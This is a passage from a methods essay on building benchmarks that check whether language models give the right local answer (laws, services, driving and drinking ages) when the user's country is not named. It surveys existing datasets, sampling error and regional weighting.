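XL-SafetyBench, by Choi and colleagues, comes closest to testing whether models use local knowledge without being asked about it directly. It has 5,500 test cases covering ten countries, with one language for each country. Of these, 4,500 are attempts to get help with harmful acts that involve local circumstances, such as fraud using the large lump-sum deposits that many South Korean tenants pay. The attempts succeeded 2.8 per cent of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 98.8 per cent with Mistral Large 3.

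The other 1,000 cases are more relevant to ordinary questions. Each is an everyday request that contains a detail likely to cause offence or legal trouble in that country. In one example from Türkiye, the user mentions planning to throw away bread, which people there consider disrespectful, while asking for help with something else. A reply passes if it shows awareness of the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 76.1 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 72.7 per cent, GPT-5.4 64.4 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick 11.5 per cent. The average pass rate across ten models was 69.5 per cent for the United States and 37.7 per cent for India.

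The researchers also sent the models 200 short messages in which the sensitive act was the main subject. The models recognised the problem in 83.2 per cent of these, but in only 49.9 per cent of the longer requests built from the same 200 sensitivities. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 scored similarly on the short messages, at 84.9 and 83.9 per cent, but on the longer requests GPT-5.4 fell to 64.4 per cent and Grok to 25.4 per cent. A test with only direct questions would not have shown this gap between them.

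This is good evidence that models often fail to use knowledge they have, but it doesn't show that they assumed the wrong country. A model may overlook a side detail simply because the longer requests contain more to deal with. The test also doesn't check whether advice changes with the locale. A model that warned every user about throwing away bread would pass the Turkish items. A test could catch this by including the same request from a place where the warning would be inappropriate.

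### The benchmarks compared

| Benchmark | Does the item name the place? | Translated or local? | Knowledge or selection? | More than one answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCLUDE | Not always, but the language often gives it away | Local exams | Knowledge | No |
| INCLUDE-2.0 | Yes, in the instructions | Local exams | Knowledge | No |
| Global-MMLU | Sometimes | Translated from English | Knowledge, much of it American | No |
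| BertaQA | The subject makes it clear | Written in Basque, then translated into English | Knowledge | No |
| MultiLoKo | The subject usually makes it clear | Local, with translations for comparison | Knowledge | Only equivalent wordings |
| IndQA | All questions concern India | Local | Knowledge and reasoning | Yes, through the criteria |
| LoFTI | Yes | Model-written texts that local annotators checked | Knowledge | Yes |
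| XL-SafetyBench, cultural part | The language and details point to it | Model-written scenarios that native speakers selected | Unprompted use of knowledge, but no choice between countries | Yes, any reply that shows awareness |

Several other benchmarks ask directly about local facts or customs. BLEnD and CulturalBench test cultural knowledge, and NormAd asks whether a described action is acceptable. GlobalOpinionQA compares models' answers to opinion questions with those of national populations. LocQA comes closer to testing whether a model selects the answer suited to the user's location, because its questions don't name the place.

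### Why a high score can mislead

Suppose a benchmark includes the multiple-choice question "What is the minimum voting age in Austria's national elections?" with the options 16, 17, 18 and 21. The correct answer is 16. This question tests whether a model can recall the Austrian rule.

Now suppose a user whose profile says Vienna writes, "I turned 17 last week. Can I vote in the next national election?" The correct answer is yes. The same model may reply that voters have to be 18, because that is the rule in the United States, Germany and many other countries. The exam question named Austria and put the right number in front of the model, while the user's message did neither. (Since 18 is a shared answer, the reply doesn't even show which country the model assumed.)

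A benchmark that names the country can overstate how often users get the right local answer. Suppose, for illustration, that a model knows the local answer to 95 per cent of questions and selects the right place for 60 per cent. If the two are independent and no places share an answer, users would get the right answer about 57 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.60), but the model would score 95 per cent on the benchmark.

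### The case for testing knowledge first

The same arithmetic is a reason to start with knowledge. A model that knows only half of the local answers can't get much more than half right, however well it works out where the user is. A low score on questions that name the country is therefore enough to reject a model that has to answer from memory. In some countries, missing knowledge is the more urgent problem. *INCLUDE-2.0* looked for questions about local facts on which 23 models, taken together, did no better than guessing in either the original language or English. These made up 13.6 per cent of the local-fact questions overall, but 34.2 per cent for Ghana and 30 per cent for Nigeria.

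Knowledge is also easier to measure. Exam questions have official answers, and a program can check which letter the model chose. Grading open-ended replies takes judgment, such as deciding whether asking "Which country are you in?" counts as a pass. The human graders in WILDSEEK agreed poorly on which replies showed the US default. Multiple-choice scores can still depend on the reply limit, however. For example, Romanou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's score in Uzbek rose by 17.2 points when they let it write longer replies, because it often explained its reasoning before giving the answer.

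The argument is weaker for models that can search the web, since they can look up a rule they haven't learned. They still have to pick which country's rule to look up, so that choice matters more for them.

If an app always tells the model the user's country, the region-conditional questions in *INCLUDE-2.0* are a reasonable first check. If it doesn't, testers could adapt those questions by removing the country from the instructions, supplying a realistic location signal and adding other countries' correct answers to the options. Spanish is a natural place to start because its questions come from 20 countries, but 4,327 of them come from Spain, compared with 48 from Panama and 20 from Nicaragua. Testers would have to write most of the questions for the smaller countries themselves.

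## Choosing and wording the questions

Testers can remove the place names from existing questions, write new ones, translate a set from another language, generate questions from documents, or collect questions that people have actually asked. Each source leaves something out, so a good set usually draws on more than one. Wording matters as much as the source, because a single word can reveal the country.

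### Removing the place names

In *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) introduced the method of collecting answers to one question for several places. They found that existing datasets had few location-dependent questions, because annotators had often rejected them as ambiguous when they couldn't agree on which place was meant. That ambiguity makes a question useful for testing which place a model assumes by default.

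Zhang and Choi made questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Software found the searches that named a place and deleted the name, along with any preposition before it. "When did women get the vote in Canada?" would become "When did women get the vote?" If the place was the subject of the sentence, the software replaced it with "we", which led to some odd wording, such as "Where do we rank among the world's largest cities?" It skipped questions that named several places or had three words or fewer left after the deletion.

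Annotators then labelled whether the answer to each shortened question depended on the place, choosing yes, no or maybe. A label needed at least two votes, and the researchers dropped questions on which the annotators split or mostly chose "maybe". Of about 2,400 questions, 37 to 46 per cent had answers that depended on the place, with the share varying by part of the dataset.

For those questions, workers checked the original place and answer, then searched English Wikipedia for up to two more places with their answers. For example, the answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1959 for the United States and 1 October 1996 for Nigeria. Other workers reviewed the results and marked 85 per cent of the pairs of place and answer as correct.

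Annotators agreed moderately. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two annotators, was 0.56 both for deciding whether a question depended on location and for reviewing the pairs. Some of the disagreement came from ambiguous questions, such as "When were electric trains introduced", which can refer to one country or the whole world. Clearer wording would settle which is meant.

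The test set has 505 combinations of question, place and answer. The United States has the most, with 42, followed by India with 20, while 240 are for places that appear fewer than five times in the dataset. This skew probably occurred because the searches were in English and the workers chose the extra places themselves.

Small samples also limit what testers can conclude. When it was not given a place, a system that looked up Wikipedia passages got 23.8 per cent of the US answers right, 10 per cent of the Indian ones and 2.9 per cent of those for rare places. Zhang and Choi conclude that models lean heavily towards assuming the United States or India. The US figure is 10 correct answers out of 42, but the Indian one is only 2 out of 20, too few to show that models assume India by default. Testers who want results for particular countries should choose the countries first and collect enough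 answers for each.

Removing place names also limits the topics. Zhang and Choi estimate that only about 4.4 per cent of the questions in Natural Questions named a place that the answer depended on. People may be more likely to name a place when they ask about somewhere else, so the method can miss everyday questions about home.

### Inventing questions

For LocQA, the researchers wrote about a dozen example questions and asked bilingual annotators to suggest more, as *Location Not Found* describes. They wanted questions that would be easy to translate and had definite, fairly stable answers. The annotators also had to avoid phrases such as "your country", which make no sense in a question to a language model.

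Testers who invent their own questions can control the wording and cover the same facts everywhere. But people tend to think of facts that differ neatly between countries rather than things they would need to know. LocQA's 44 questions include "What is the shape of a stop sign?" and "How many characters are there in the shortest word?" One is about the emergency number, and none is about medicines or visas. Testers would probably get more useful questions by giving residents a situation, such as a first week in a new job or a child with a fever, and asking what they would need to find out.

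### Translating an existing set

In *XLQA*, Roh, Ju and Lee (2025) started with 3,000 English questions from existing datasets. GPT-4.1 translated each question into seven languages and back, then judged whether the meaning was still the same. The researchers dropped a question if its meaning changed in any language. They then told GPT-4.1 to search the web and write an answer for each language that suited a region where people mainly speak it. When an answer differed in meaning from the English one, three annotators checked it against the evidence.

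Roh and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1, which had written the reference answers. It matched them exactly 88.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with 26.0 per cent for the next best model, Gemma 3 12B. They present GPT-4.1 as an upper bound on performance, but it was being compared with its own answers, and exact matching gave it a further advantage because it was likely to choose the same wording twice. Some of the gap may be real, because the other four models are small, but the test can't show how much. A benchmark shouldn't compare the model that drafted its reference answers with other models.

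The other models' scores may not reflect their default behaviour either. In the main results, Qwen3 averaged 33.0 on a measure of word overlap. In a separate experiment, it averaged the same when instructed to answer for a region where people speak the language, but 23.5 without that instruction. The main results therefore seem to come from models that already had a location signal.

Roh and colleagues report that 2,356 of the 3,000 questions, or 73.9 per cent, are sensitive to location, but 2,356 is 78.5 per cent of 3,000. Their percentages for individual languages are also too low. All of the percentages are consistent with a total of about 3,190 questions, so the researchers may have calculated them before removing some questions.

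### When a different answer is not a local difference

Neither percentage is a good estimate of how many questions depend on location. Roh and colleagues' examples of questions that got conflicting answers include "Who has the most Grammys?" and "When was the last time the Lakers made the playoffs?" The correct answer to each is the same in Seoul and Los Angeles. If GPT-4.1 answered them differently in different languages, the most likely reasons are mistakes and out-of-date web pages.

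Their main example is harder to judge. The English question "How long did it take the Twin Towers to be built?" gets the answer 11 years, for the World Trade Center in New York. The Korean version gets 4 years, for the LG Twin Towers in Seoul, and the Chinese version gets 6 years, for a complex in Tianjin.

The facts about these buildings are the same in every country. The LG towers took four years to build whoever is asking, and only the buildings the words refer to change. "The emergency number", by contrast, describes a role, and the number that fills it differs between countries. Roh and colleagues define a location-sensitive question as one whose answer may vary even when its intended meaning stays the same. The Twin Towers question doesn't meet that definition, because the English question was about the towers in New York.

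Translating back into English is unlikely to catch this problem. The Korean phrase means "twin buildings", which a model can easily turn back into "Twin Towers". A translator who knew which buildings the English question meant could have removed the difference by naming the World Trade Center.

Such questions may still be worth testing. Someone in Seoul who types the Korean phrase may well mean the local towers, and an answer about New York would then be unhelpful. But testers need evidence of what residents mean by the phrase, which they could get by asking a few dozen. They should also report these questions separately from those about laws and services, and prefer replies that name the building.

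### Generating questions from documents

A model can generate questions quickly, but the source material limits what those questions can test. *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025) describes a set of questions about images built from culturally important entries in Wikidata, a public database. Questions about a particular temple or dish usually have the same answer for everyone, so they are poorly suited to testing whether a model adapts its answers to the user's location.

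News articles are a better source of facts that vary by country, such as which agency publishes the census. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) built LocalNewsQA from such articles. It is entirely in English, so translation can't explain a change of answer. However, news articles rarely explain what every local reader already knows, such as how to see a doctor.

### Collecting questions people ask

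*NativQA* (Hasan, Hasanain and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to collect local questions on a large scale. The researchers asked residents and native speakers to write 10 to 50 search queries on each of 18 topics, such as food, travel and religion, with a particular city or region in mind. GPT-4 wrote ten similar queries for each query they wrote. The researchers then entered the queries into Google with the location and language set, and collected the questions and answers from its "People also ask" box. They used those questions as new queries and repeated the process three to seven times.

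This produced 154,725 pairs of questions and answers in seven languages, for places including Doha, Dhaka, Delhi and Istanbul. Annotators removed unreliable websites and unsuitable questions, leaving 63,757 pairs. Losses were heaviest for languages with little text on the web. Only 561 of 11,503 pairs for Kathmandu remained, mainly because Google often returned results in Hindi or English instead of Nepali.

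Many of the questions name the place, as in "Do I need a visa to visit Qatar?" Hasan and colleagues also had annotators label whether each question was related to the intended location. The most promising questions for testing default locations are those labeled "maybe", which could apply there or elsewhere, such as "What is the most visited mall?" and "How many medical colleges?"

Some rejected questions are worth repairing. The guidelines exclude "Who is the chief minister of India?" because each Indian state has its own chief minister. Removing "of India" and using a state as the locale makes it a good unstated-location question.

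Search queries are also shorter than most chatbot messages, averaging about six words in this dataset. Forum posts may be closer in style. According to Hasan and colleagues, *CaLMQA* (2024) combined questions from community web forums with ones that native speakers wrote. Real chatbot queries, such as those in WILDSEEK, are closer still, but testers can write a gold answer only if they know or can assign the user's location. Chatbot logs also leave out people who don't use chatbots, perhaps because the answers have been poor for their country.

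A practical compromise is to take the topics from real queries and have residents write the final wording.

### One question in English and Spanish

The minimum driving age is a suitable fact to ask about because it varies by country. The usual minimum for driving a car alone is 17 in the United Kingdom, 18 in Spain and 16 in Colombia.

LocQA includes the question "What is the minimum age to apply for a driver's license?" The term and spelling are American (the British write "driving licence"), so a model that replies with a US age may be following the wording. "Apply" is also a problem, because people in Britain can apply for a provisional licence at 15 years and 9 months but normally can't drive a car until they are 17. "How old do you have to be to drive a car on your own?" avoids both problems.

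The Spanish version is more difficult because the everyday words differ between countries.

| Spanish draft | What it gives away |
|---|---|
| ¿A qué edad me puedo sacar el carné? | Probably Spain, where *carné* is a common word for the licence |
| ¿A qué edad puedo sacar el brevete? | Peru, where people call the licence a *brevete* |
| ¿A qué edad puedo manejar un carro? | Latin America, but probably not Argentina, where people call a car an *auto* |
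| ¿Desde qué edad se puede conducir un automóvil sin acompañante? | Very little, but it sounds formal |

The usual translation checks wouldn't catch the first three. For example, *Do You Know About My Nation* (2025) reports translating 1,000 questions from each of six languages back into English to compare them with the originals, and having language experts review grammar and clarity. The drafts with *carné* and *brevete* would both pass, because both words translate back as "licence" and both drafts are clear and grammatical.

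LocQA's translators had to keep general words such as "parliament" instead of using a country's own name for the institution. That rule helps with official terms but not with everyday words that vary by region, such as *carro*. Where dialects differed, the translators chose the more official phrase or, if neither was more official, the one from the most populous country. In Spanish, choosing by population would usually mean Mexican wording, which is itself a location signal.

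A better check is to show the draft to speakers from several countries and ask where they think the writer lives. If most of them name the same country, the question needs rewording. Here the fourth draft is the safest, and a slightly more formal English version would match it: "From what age can people drive a car unaccompanied?" Few people would type either sentence, so the test is somewhat less realistic. The testers can keep "manejar un carro" for a separate test of whether models pick up on regional vocabulary.

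### Control questions

A test set also needs questions whose answers don't depend on location, so that testers can tell a model that handles location badly from one that is weak in the language or the subject. For example, a set that asks "How much can I drink before driving?", whose answer depends on the country, could also ask "Does alcohol slow a driver's reactions?" If a model does well on both questions in English and badly on both in Spanish, the problem is more likely to be its Spanish than its handling of location.

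Control questions should be similar to the main questions in topic, length and difficulty. The examples used in LocQA to show models the answer format, such as "What is 2+2?", have the same answer everywhere but are too easy to reveal much. Some questions seem universal but aren't, such as "At what temperature does water boil?" The answer should be in Fahrenheit (212 degrees) in the United States and in Celsius (100 degrees) in Germany, and the temperature is lower in La Paz because of the altitude.

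Controls can also show whether adding a location confuses the model. Zhang and Choi found that adding a date to questions whose answers don't change over time lowered accuracy from 44.2 to 28.8 per cent for a system that looked up Wikipedia passages, and from 27.2 to 19.5 per cent for one that answered from memory. Both systems are far weaker than current models, but testers can easily run the same check with locations by asking each control question with and without a location in the user's profile.

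The other controls are tasks that don't call for the location, such as shortening an email. Without them, a question set can't detect location leakage, where the model mentions the place unnecessarily. The scoring rule should penalise those mentions but not every local feature, since British spelling in the email is fine for a user in Britain. Residents should check these tasks too, because location can matter unexpectedly. For example, spreadsheet formulas need semicolons instead of commas under many European settings.

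### Balancing frequency and harm

If testers choose questions only by how often people ask them, a mistake on many of them will do little damage. In Hasan and colleagues' data, the largest topic was names for Arabic and literature for Assamese, though this partly reflects the topics the researchers chose and isn't a direct measure of what people ask. If testers choose only by potential harm, they will learn little about most people's experience.

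The total harm from a type of question is roughly the number of times people ask it, multiplied by the chance of a wrong answer and the harm each wrong answer does. The test measures the chance of a wrong answer, but testers need rough estimates of the other two to decide how many questions of each type to include. Suppose that 1,000 people ask about tipping for every 50 who ask about a tax deadline, and that a wrong answer costs £2 for tipping and £100 for the deadline, as before. If every answer were wrong, the errors about tipping would cost £2,000 and those about tax £5,000. The test should therefore include more questions about tax, even though far fewer people ask about it.

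This calculation works poorly for suicidal crises and other emergencies, because any figure for the harm is a guess, and a large enough guess would fill the whole set with emergency questions. It is more sensible to set a minimum number of these questions first. A model that fails one in ten of them would have about a 35 per cent chance of passing a set of 10, but only about a 0.5 per cent chance of passing a set of 50. The questions have to differ in more than wording, since a model is likely to get rewordings of the same question all right or all wrong.

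Including extra emergency questions distorts the overall score, so testers should correct for it. For example, a set of 100 questions might include 40 about emergencies, although emergencies make up only 1 per cent of what people ask. If a model gets 12 of the 40 wrong (30 per cent) and 3 of the other 60 (5 per cent), its unweighted failure rate is 15 per cent, but weighting the two groups by how often people ask them gives about 5.3 per cent. The weighted figure is the better estimate of ordinary use, but emergency failures barely affect it, so testers should also report the 30 per cent.

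## Choosing the regions and weighting them

Once the questions are ready, testers must decide which places to ask about, how many questions each place needs and how much each place counts towards the overall score.

### The level at which the answer changes

Testers can find the right unit of location for a question by checking whether the correct answer differs between two places in the same country. If it does, they compare smaller areas within each place until the answer no longer differs.

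Testers should record the geographic unit, such as country or city, for each question in each country. The adult minimum wage, for example, is the same in Leeds and Cardiff, so the United Kingdom needs only one gold answer. In the United States, Kansas and Illinois have different minimum wages, and Chicago's is higher than the Illinois state minimum, so the unit for the same question is the city.

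*CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) used a similar check to filter questions about French regions. A model judged whether each question would keep the same answer if another French region replaced the one it was about. If so, the question couldn't get the top score for regional specificity.

A geographic unit that is too large makes the benchmark mark correct answers wrong, while one that is too small mostly wastes work but can also mislead. For example, the United States has more than 3,000 counties, and asking for the emergency number in each would produce thousands of correct answers from one fact.

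The available data also limit the choice of regions. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) uses US counties because they are the smallest administrative unit with consistently reported social and economic statistics, and because they fit electoral and government boundaries. These are good reasons when the gold answers come from official statistics, but many everyday answers don't change at a county line. School rules may depend on the school district, and rubbish collection day may depend on the street.

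For recommendations, even a city can be too large a region. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) points out that neighbourhoods in the same city differ sharply in income and access to services, and that few studies have examined which places models mention at the neighbourhood level. A test that scores restaurant suggestions for "Chicago" could give full marks to a model that only recommends restaurants in the city centre.

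### Several countries for each language

If a test includes only one country per language, testers can't tell a model that adapts to the user's country from one with a fixed default for each language. For example, a model that answers every question in Spanish with facts about Spain gets full marks if Spain is the only Spanish-speaking country in the test, but 25 per cent if the test covers four such countries, including Spain, with equal numbers of questions and no shared answers.

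Testing only one country per language can also hide gaps in knowledge. Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, generated more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions about the culture of 20 Latin American countries from Wikipedia articles, and made a similar set about Spain. All nine models with published results did better on Spain than on Spanish-speaking Latin America when asked in Spanish. The gap ranged from 2.2 points for Mistral Large (87.6 per cent on Spain and 85.4 on Latin America) to 10.3 for Qwen2.5 14B (79.1 and 68.8). Even PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, scored 4.9 points higher on Spain. A test that used only Spain would have missed this difference, although the questions about Spain may be easier, since they come from different articles.

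Vocabulary shows a similar pattern. Kawasaki (2026), in *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries*, told ten models that they came from a particular country and asked which words they would use for everyday things, such as a car. When the models chose from a list, nine scored highest for Spain and all ten scored lowest for Chile. Chile had the fourth-largest collection of online text among the 21 countries, so a lack of text doesn't easily explain its result. Testers can't assume that models will do well on a country because it has plenty of text online.

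Country rankings also depend on how the questions are asked. Equatorial Guinea came third on average when models chose from a list, but last when they had to accept or reject one word at a time. Kawasaki suggests that the country's vocabulary is close enough to Spain's for models to choose well from a list without knowing much about Equatorial Guinea.

A reasonable set of regions for Spanish would include Spain and Mexico as likely defaults, Chile as a difficult case, a small country such as Panama, and the United States. Testers should favour questions whose answers differ between these countries.

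### What models know about American counties

LocalBench has 14,782 questions about 526 counties in 49 US states. Gao and colleagues based 6,120 of them on the census and other official sources, using 34 statistics for each of 180 counties (60 urban, 60 suburban and 60 rural). Half of these questions ask for a figure, such as median household income, and half compare two counties. OpenAI's o3 wrote the rest, 4,662 from local news articles and 4,000 from local forums on Reddit. An example question in o3's instructions asks which fungus linked to bird droppings caused a health concern in Honolulu.

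The results cover 11 models, two of which were tested both with and without web access, making 13 systems in total. A language model graded the non-numerical answers, and its grades matched those of human graders on 96 per cent of a sample of 200. Numerical answers had to be within 2 per cent of the correct figure.

| System | Correct on non-numerical questions (%) | Correct on numerical questions (%) |
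|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web access | 56.8 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4.1 with web access | 35.6 | 15.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 27.3 | 6.6 |

Web access improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 4.3 points. Gao and colleagues report a 13.6-point improvement for Gemini, but that figure matches the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro with web access and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash without it. With web access, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the non-numerical questions fell by 11.4 points. It declined to answer about 7 per cent of those questions, having answered all of them without web access, so refusals can't explain the whole drop.

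These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better, especially with search. The questions are unlike most of what people ask a chatbot. The news articles date from 2020 and 2021, and an income estimate that is 3 per cent out counts as wrong, although it would satisfy most users. The questions also name the county, so they test only what the model knows. Still, the low scores suggest that a model that assumes its user is American may know little about that user's county.

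*Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (Gao and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) compares types of place using more than 12,000 questions from official statistics, local news and social media. Models did better on urban areas than on rural ones when the questions came from news, but worse when they came from social media. The researchers attribute the social media result to slang and more complex conversations. Because the gap between urban and rural areas depends on the source of the questions, testers who compare regions should use the same mix of sources in each.

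### What models know about French regions

CARTE has 3,132 multiple-choice questions in French, covering the 13 regions of metropolitan France and 12 topics, from farming to regional vocabulary. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 4,354 candidate questions from documents the researchers had selected. Two volunteers checked about a quarter of the candidates and judged 88.8 per cent of those correct. Claude Opus 5 then screened the rest, using the volunteers' verdicts as examples. People also reviewed 190 questions that fewer than a tenth of the models had answered correctly, and removed 41.

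Almeida Carneiro and colleagues tested 32 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The models scored highest on Île-de-France, the region around Paris, with an average of about 64 per cent, and lowest on Centre-Val de Loire, the region around Orléans and Tours, with about 52 per cent. They averaged about 68 per cent on questions about France as a whole, so a test with only national questions would have overstated how much the models know about France.

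The researchers attribute the regional differences to the models' training data, because the regions ranked similarly for French, European and general models. But all the models answered the same questions, so the rankings would also be similar if some regions had harder questions. The mix of topics differs between regions. Institutions and government, the topic on which the models did best, makes up 13 per cent of the questions about Île-de-France but only 4 per cent of those about Centre-Val de Loire. Population statistics, one of the topics on which they did worst, makes up 5 per cent and 15 per cent respectively.

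The gap may also be smaller in stronger models. The 32 open-weight models have at most about 30 billion parameters, and the best of them got about 76 per cent of all the questions right. Gemini 3.8 Flash got about 95 per cent, although it may have had an advantage because a related model wrote the questions. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues didn't break down its score by region. They also left out the overseas regions, such as Réunion and Guadeloupe, where conditions differ most from those in Paris.

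### How many questions each place needs

A score based on few questions depends partly on which questions the testers happened to choose. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from all the similar questions the testers could have asked. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The margin is widest when p is 50 per cent.

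| Questions per country | Margin at 50% accuracy | Margin for the difference between two countries |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | ±15 points | ±21 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±14 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±4 points |

A model that scores 50 per cent for one country on LocQA's 44 questions could plausibly score anywhere from 35 to 65 per cent on similar questions. The last column applies when each country has its own questions. With 44 questions each, a country where the model scores 60 per cent and one where it scores 45 could easily rank in the opposite order in a new test.

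Ranking many countries makes the problem worse. Suppose a model would get half of all possible questions right for each of 20 countries, and each country has its own sample of 44 questions. The highest and lowest scores would typically be about 28 points apart by luck alone. With 1,000 questions per country, the gap would be about 6 points.

Asking the same questions about every country makes scores easier to compare, because a difficult question then tends to lower all of them. Suppose a model answers 100 questions for each of two countries. It gets 15 right only for the first country, 5 right only for the second, and the rest right for both or neither. The difference is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 8.5, so it is probably real. If each country had its own 100 questions, the margin would be about 14 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.

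The formula gives too small a margin when questions are related, as when several come from one article. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends grouping such questions when calculating the margin. The formula also fails at extreme scores, giving a margin of zero for a model that gets 44 out of 44 right. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends other methods for small tests, including the Wilson interval, which gives a range of about 92 to 100 per cent for that score. In one of the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95 per cent interval contained the true score only 92.5 per cent of the time.

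LocalBench has about 28 questions per county, which gives a margin of error of about 18 points, so it can't rank counties. It can compare rural and urban counties much better, because it has 3,793 questions on rural counties and 6,823 on urban ones. In CARTE, the difference between Île-de-France (324 questions) and Centre-Val de Loire (137) has a margin of error of about 10 points for a single model. Averaging over many models narrows this somewhat, so the twelve-point gap between the two regions is unlikely to be luck alone. But Occitanie and Pays de la Loire averaged within about a point of Centre-Val de Loire, so any of the three could be the region the models know least about.

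Testers with a limited budget have to choose between covering more countries and measuring each one more precisely. Three thousand gold answers could cover 3 countries with a margin of error of 3 points each, or 30 countries with a margin of 10. Testing 30 countries is better for finding places where a model fails badly, while testing 3 is better for measuring whether an update has improved the model by a few points.

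### How much each place should count

Suppose two models have the following invented scores in a country of 100 million people and a country of 5 million.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Large country | 90% | 80% |
| Small country | 50% | 70% |
| Overall, equal weights | 70% | 75% |
| Overall, population weights | 88.1% | 79.5% |
| Overall, worst region | 50% | 70% |

Model X ranks first if the testers weight by population, and Model Y ranks first under the other two methods. The testers can't tell from the scores which method is right, because each depends on a judgement about who should count.

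Population weights count every person equally. They make sense for estimating how often people get a correct answer, provided that people in both countries use the model at similar rates. If usage rates differ, a company can weight by users instead. But people may avoid a model because it serves their country badly, in which case user weights make the problem look smaller. Population weights can also hide a complete failure. If Model X fell from 50 per cent to zero in the small country, its overall score would drop by only 2.4 points. LocQA's results suggest that models tend to represent larger populations better, so population weights give the most weight to places where models already do well.

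If every country has equal weight, each person in a small country counts 20 times as much as each person in a country with 20 times the population. This is hard to defend when estimating total benefit to users, but reasonable when the aim is to find out how many countries' laws and services a model handles well, for example when an international body is choosing a model for all its members.

Reporting only the worst region's score makes sense if good service in one place can't make up for bad service in another. This is the best choice for emergency and crisis phone numbers, where a company should meet a minimum standard everywhere it offers the product. It is a poor measure of general quality, because it ignores improvements in every other region.

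Testers can also weight places unintentionally. If they pool all the questions, each place counts in proportion to its number of questions. In CARTE's overall score, Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur, with 331 questions, counts more than twice as much as Centre-Val de Loire. If testers instead average by language first, all the Spanish-speaking countries together count the same as Iceland.

The worst-region score is also the most sensitive to luck. If 20 countries all have a true score of 50 per cent, as in the earlier example, and each is tested with 44 questions, the lowest measured score would typically be about 36 per cent. Before reporting that a model fails in a particular country, testers should ask it a new set of questions about that country and use the new score.

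## Establishing the correct answer for laws, services and health

Gold answers are simplest to store in a spreadsheet with a row for each question and a column for each place, but one number per cell is not enough for a question like "What is the legal drinking age?" German shops can sell beer to 16-year-olds but spirits only to adults. In England people must be 18 to buy alcohol, but a 17-year-old can legally drink cider with a pub meal. Graders given only "16" or "18" will fail some correct replies and pass some incomplete ones.

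### A record for the drinking age

Testers can avoid this by writing a record for each place, with separate fields for buying, drinking, exceptions, the official source, the date of the last check and the date of the next one. The table gives draft records for five places. Before using one, a tester would still have to open the source, confirm the entry and add the date.

| Place | Age to buy | Age to drink | Main exceptions | Official source | Check again |
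|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 18 | 18 in pubs and other licensed premises; at home, adults may not give alcohol to a child under 5 | Beer, wine or cider with a table meal at 16 or 17, if an adult is present and buys it | Licensing Act 2003; Children and Young Persons Act 1933 | Yearly |
| Germany | 16 for beer and wine, 18 for spirits | The same, but only in public places | Beer or wine from 14 with a parent or guardian | Youth Protection Act, section 9 | Every six months, because the states' health ministers called in 2025 for an end to the exception |
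| Denmark | In shops, 16 for drinks below 6% alcohol and 18 for stronger ones; 18 in bars | No minimum | None | Act on sales of tobacco and alcohol to minors; Restaurant Act | Yearly (the 6% limit dates from 2025) |
| Wisconsin, US | 21 | 21 | Any age with a parent, guardian or spouse who is old enough to drink | Wisconsin Statutes, section 125.07 | After each legislative session |
| Kuwait | Sale banned at every age | Drinking in public banned at every age | None for ordinary residents | Penal Code | Yearly |

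Denmark has no minimum age for drinking, so a 15-year-old who drinks at home breaks no law. Kuwait has no minimum age either, but because it bans drinking at every age, and an adult who drinks in public can face prosecution. Researchers should therefore enter "no minimum" or "banned at every age" in the record, because an empty field could mean either, or that nobody has looked.

For the legal drinking age, Canada needs a national record that contains no age and points to the provinces, because the age is 18 in Alberta, Manitoba and Quebec and 19 elsewhere. Every US state sets the age at 21, because federal law withholds highway funding from states that don't. The exceptions vary by state, so state records can share the rule and differ only in the exceptions field.

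The tester must also mark which fields a reply to each question has to mention. "21" is enough for someone asking about the drinking age in Wisconsin before a trip with friends. It is wrong for a 19-year-old who asks whether she can have a beer with her father in Milwaukee, because her question is about the exception for people drinking with a parent.

### Matching laws by what they do

"Legal drinking age" refers to a rule about buying alcohol in one country and a rule about drinking it in another, so the answers aren't strictly comparable. A better question is "At what age can someone buy ordinary beer in a shop without an adult?" The answer is 18 in England, 16 in Germany and Denmark, and 21 in Wisconsin, while Kuwait bans alcohol sales.

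*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for 55 legal issues in China, California and Germany. It matched laws by the problem they deal with, even where the legal terms and consequences differ. For example, if a 16-year-old in China buys a paid online membership, the contract may depend on a guardian's approval. In California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent, before or after the purchase.

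For each issue and place, the researchers wrote a short statement of the rule, the expected outcome and the supporting legal authorities. They then wrote seven versions of the facts for each issue, leaving out terms that would reveal the country, and had a model turn these into 6,149 questions. Many of the wrong options state another jurisdiction's rule, while others reverse the right answer or apply a rule too broadly. Including other jurisdictions' rules among the wrong options is an easy way to improve any multiple-choice test of location. If the options for the beer question are 16, 18 and 21, a wrong choice suggests which country's rule the model applied.

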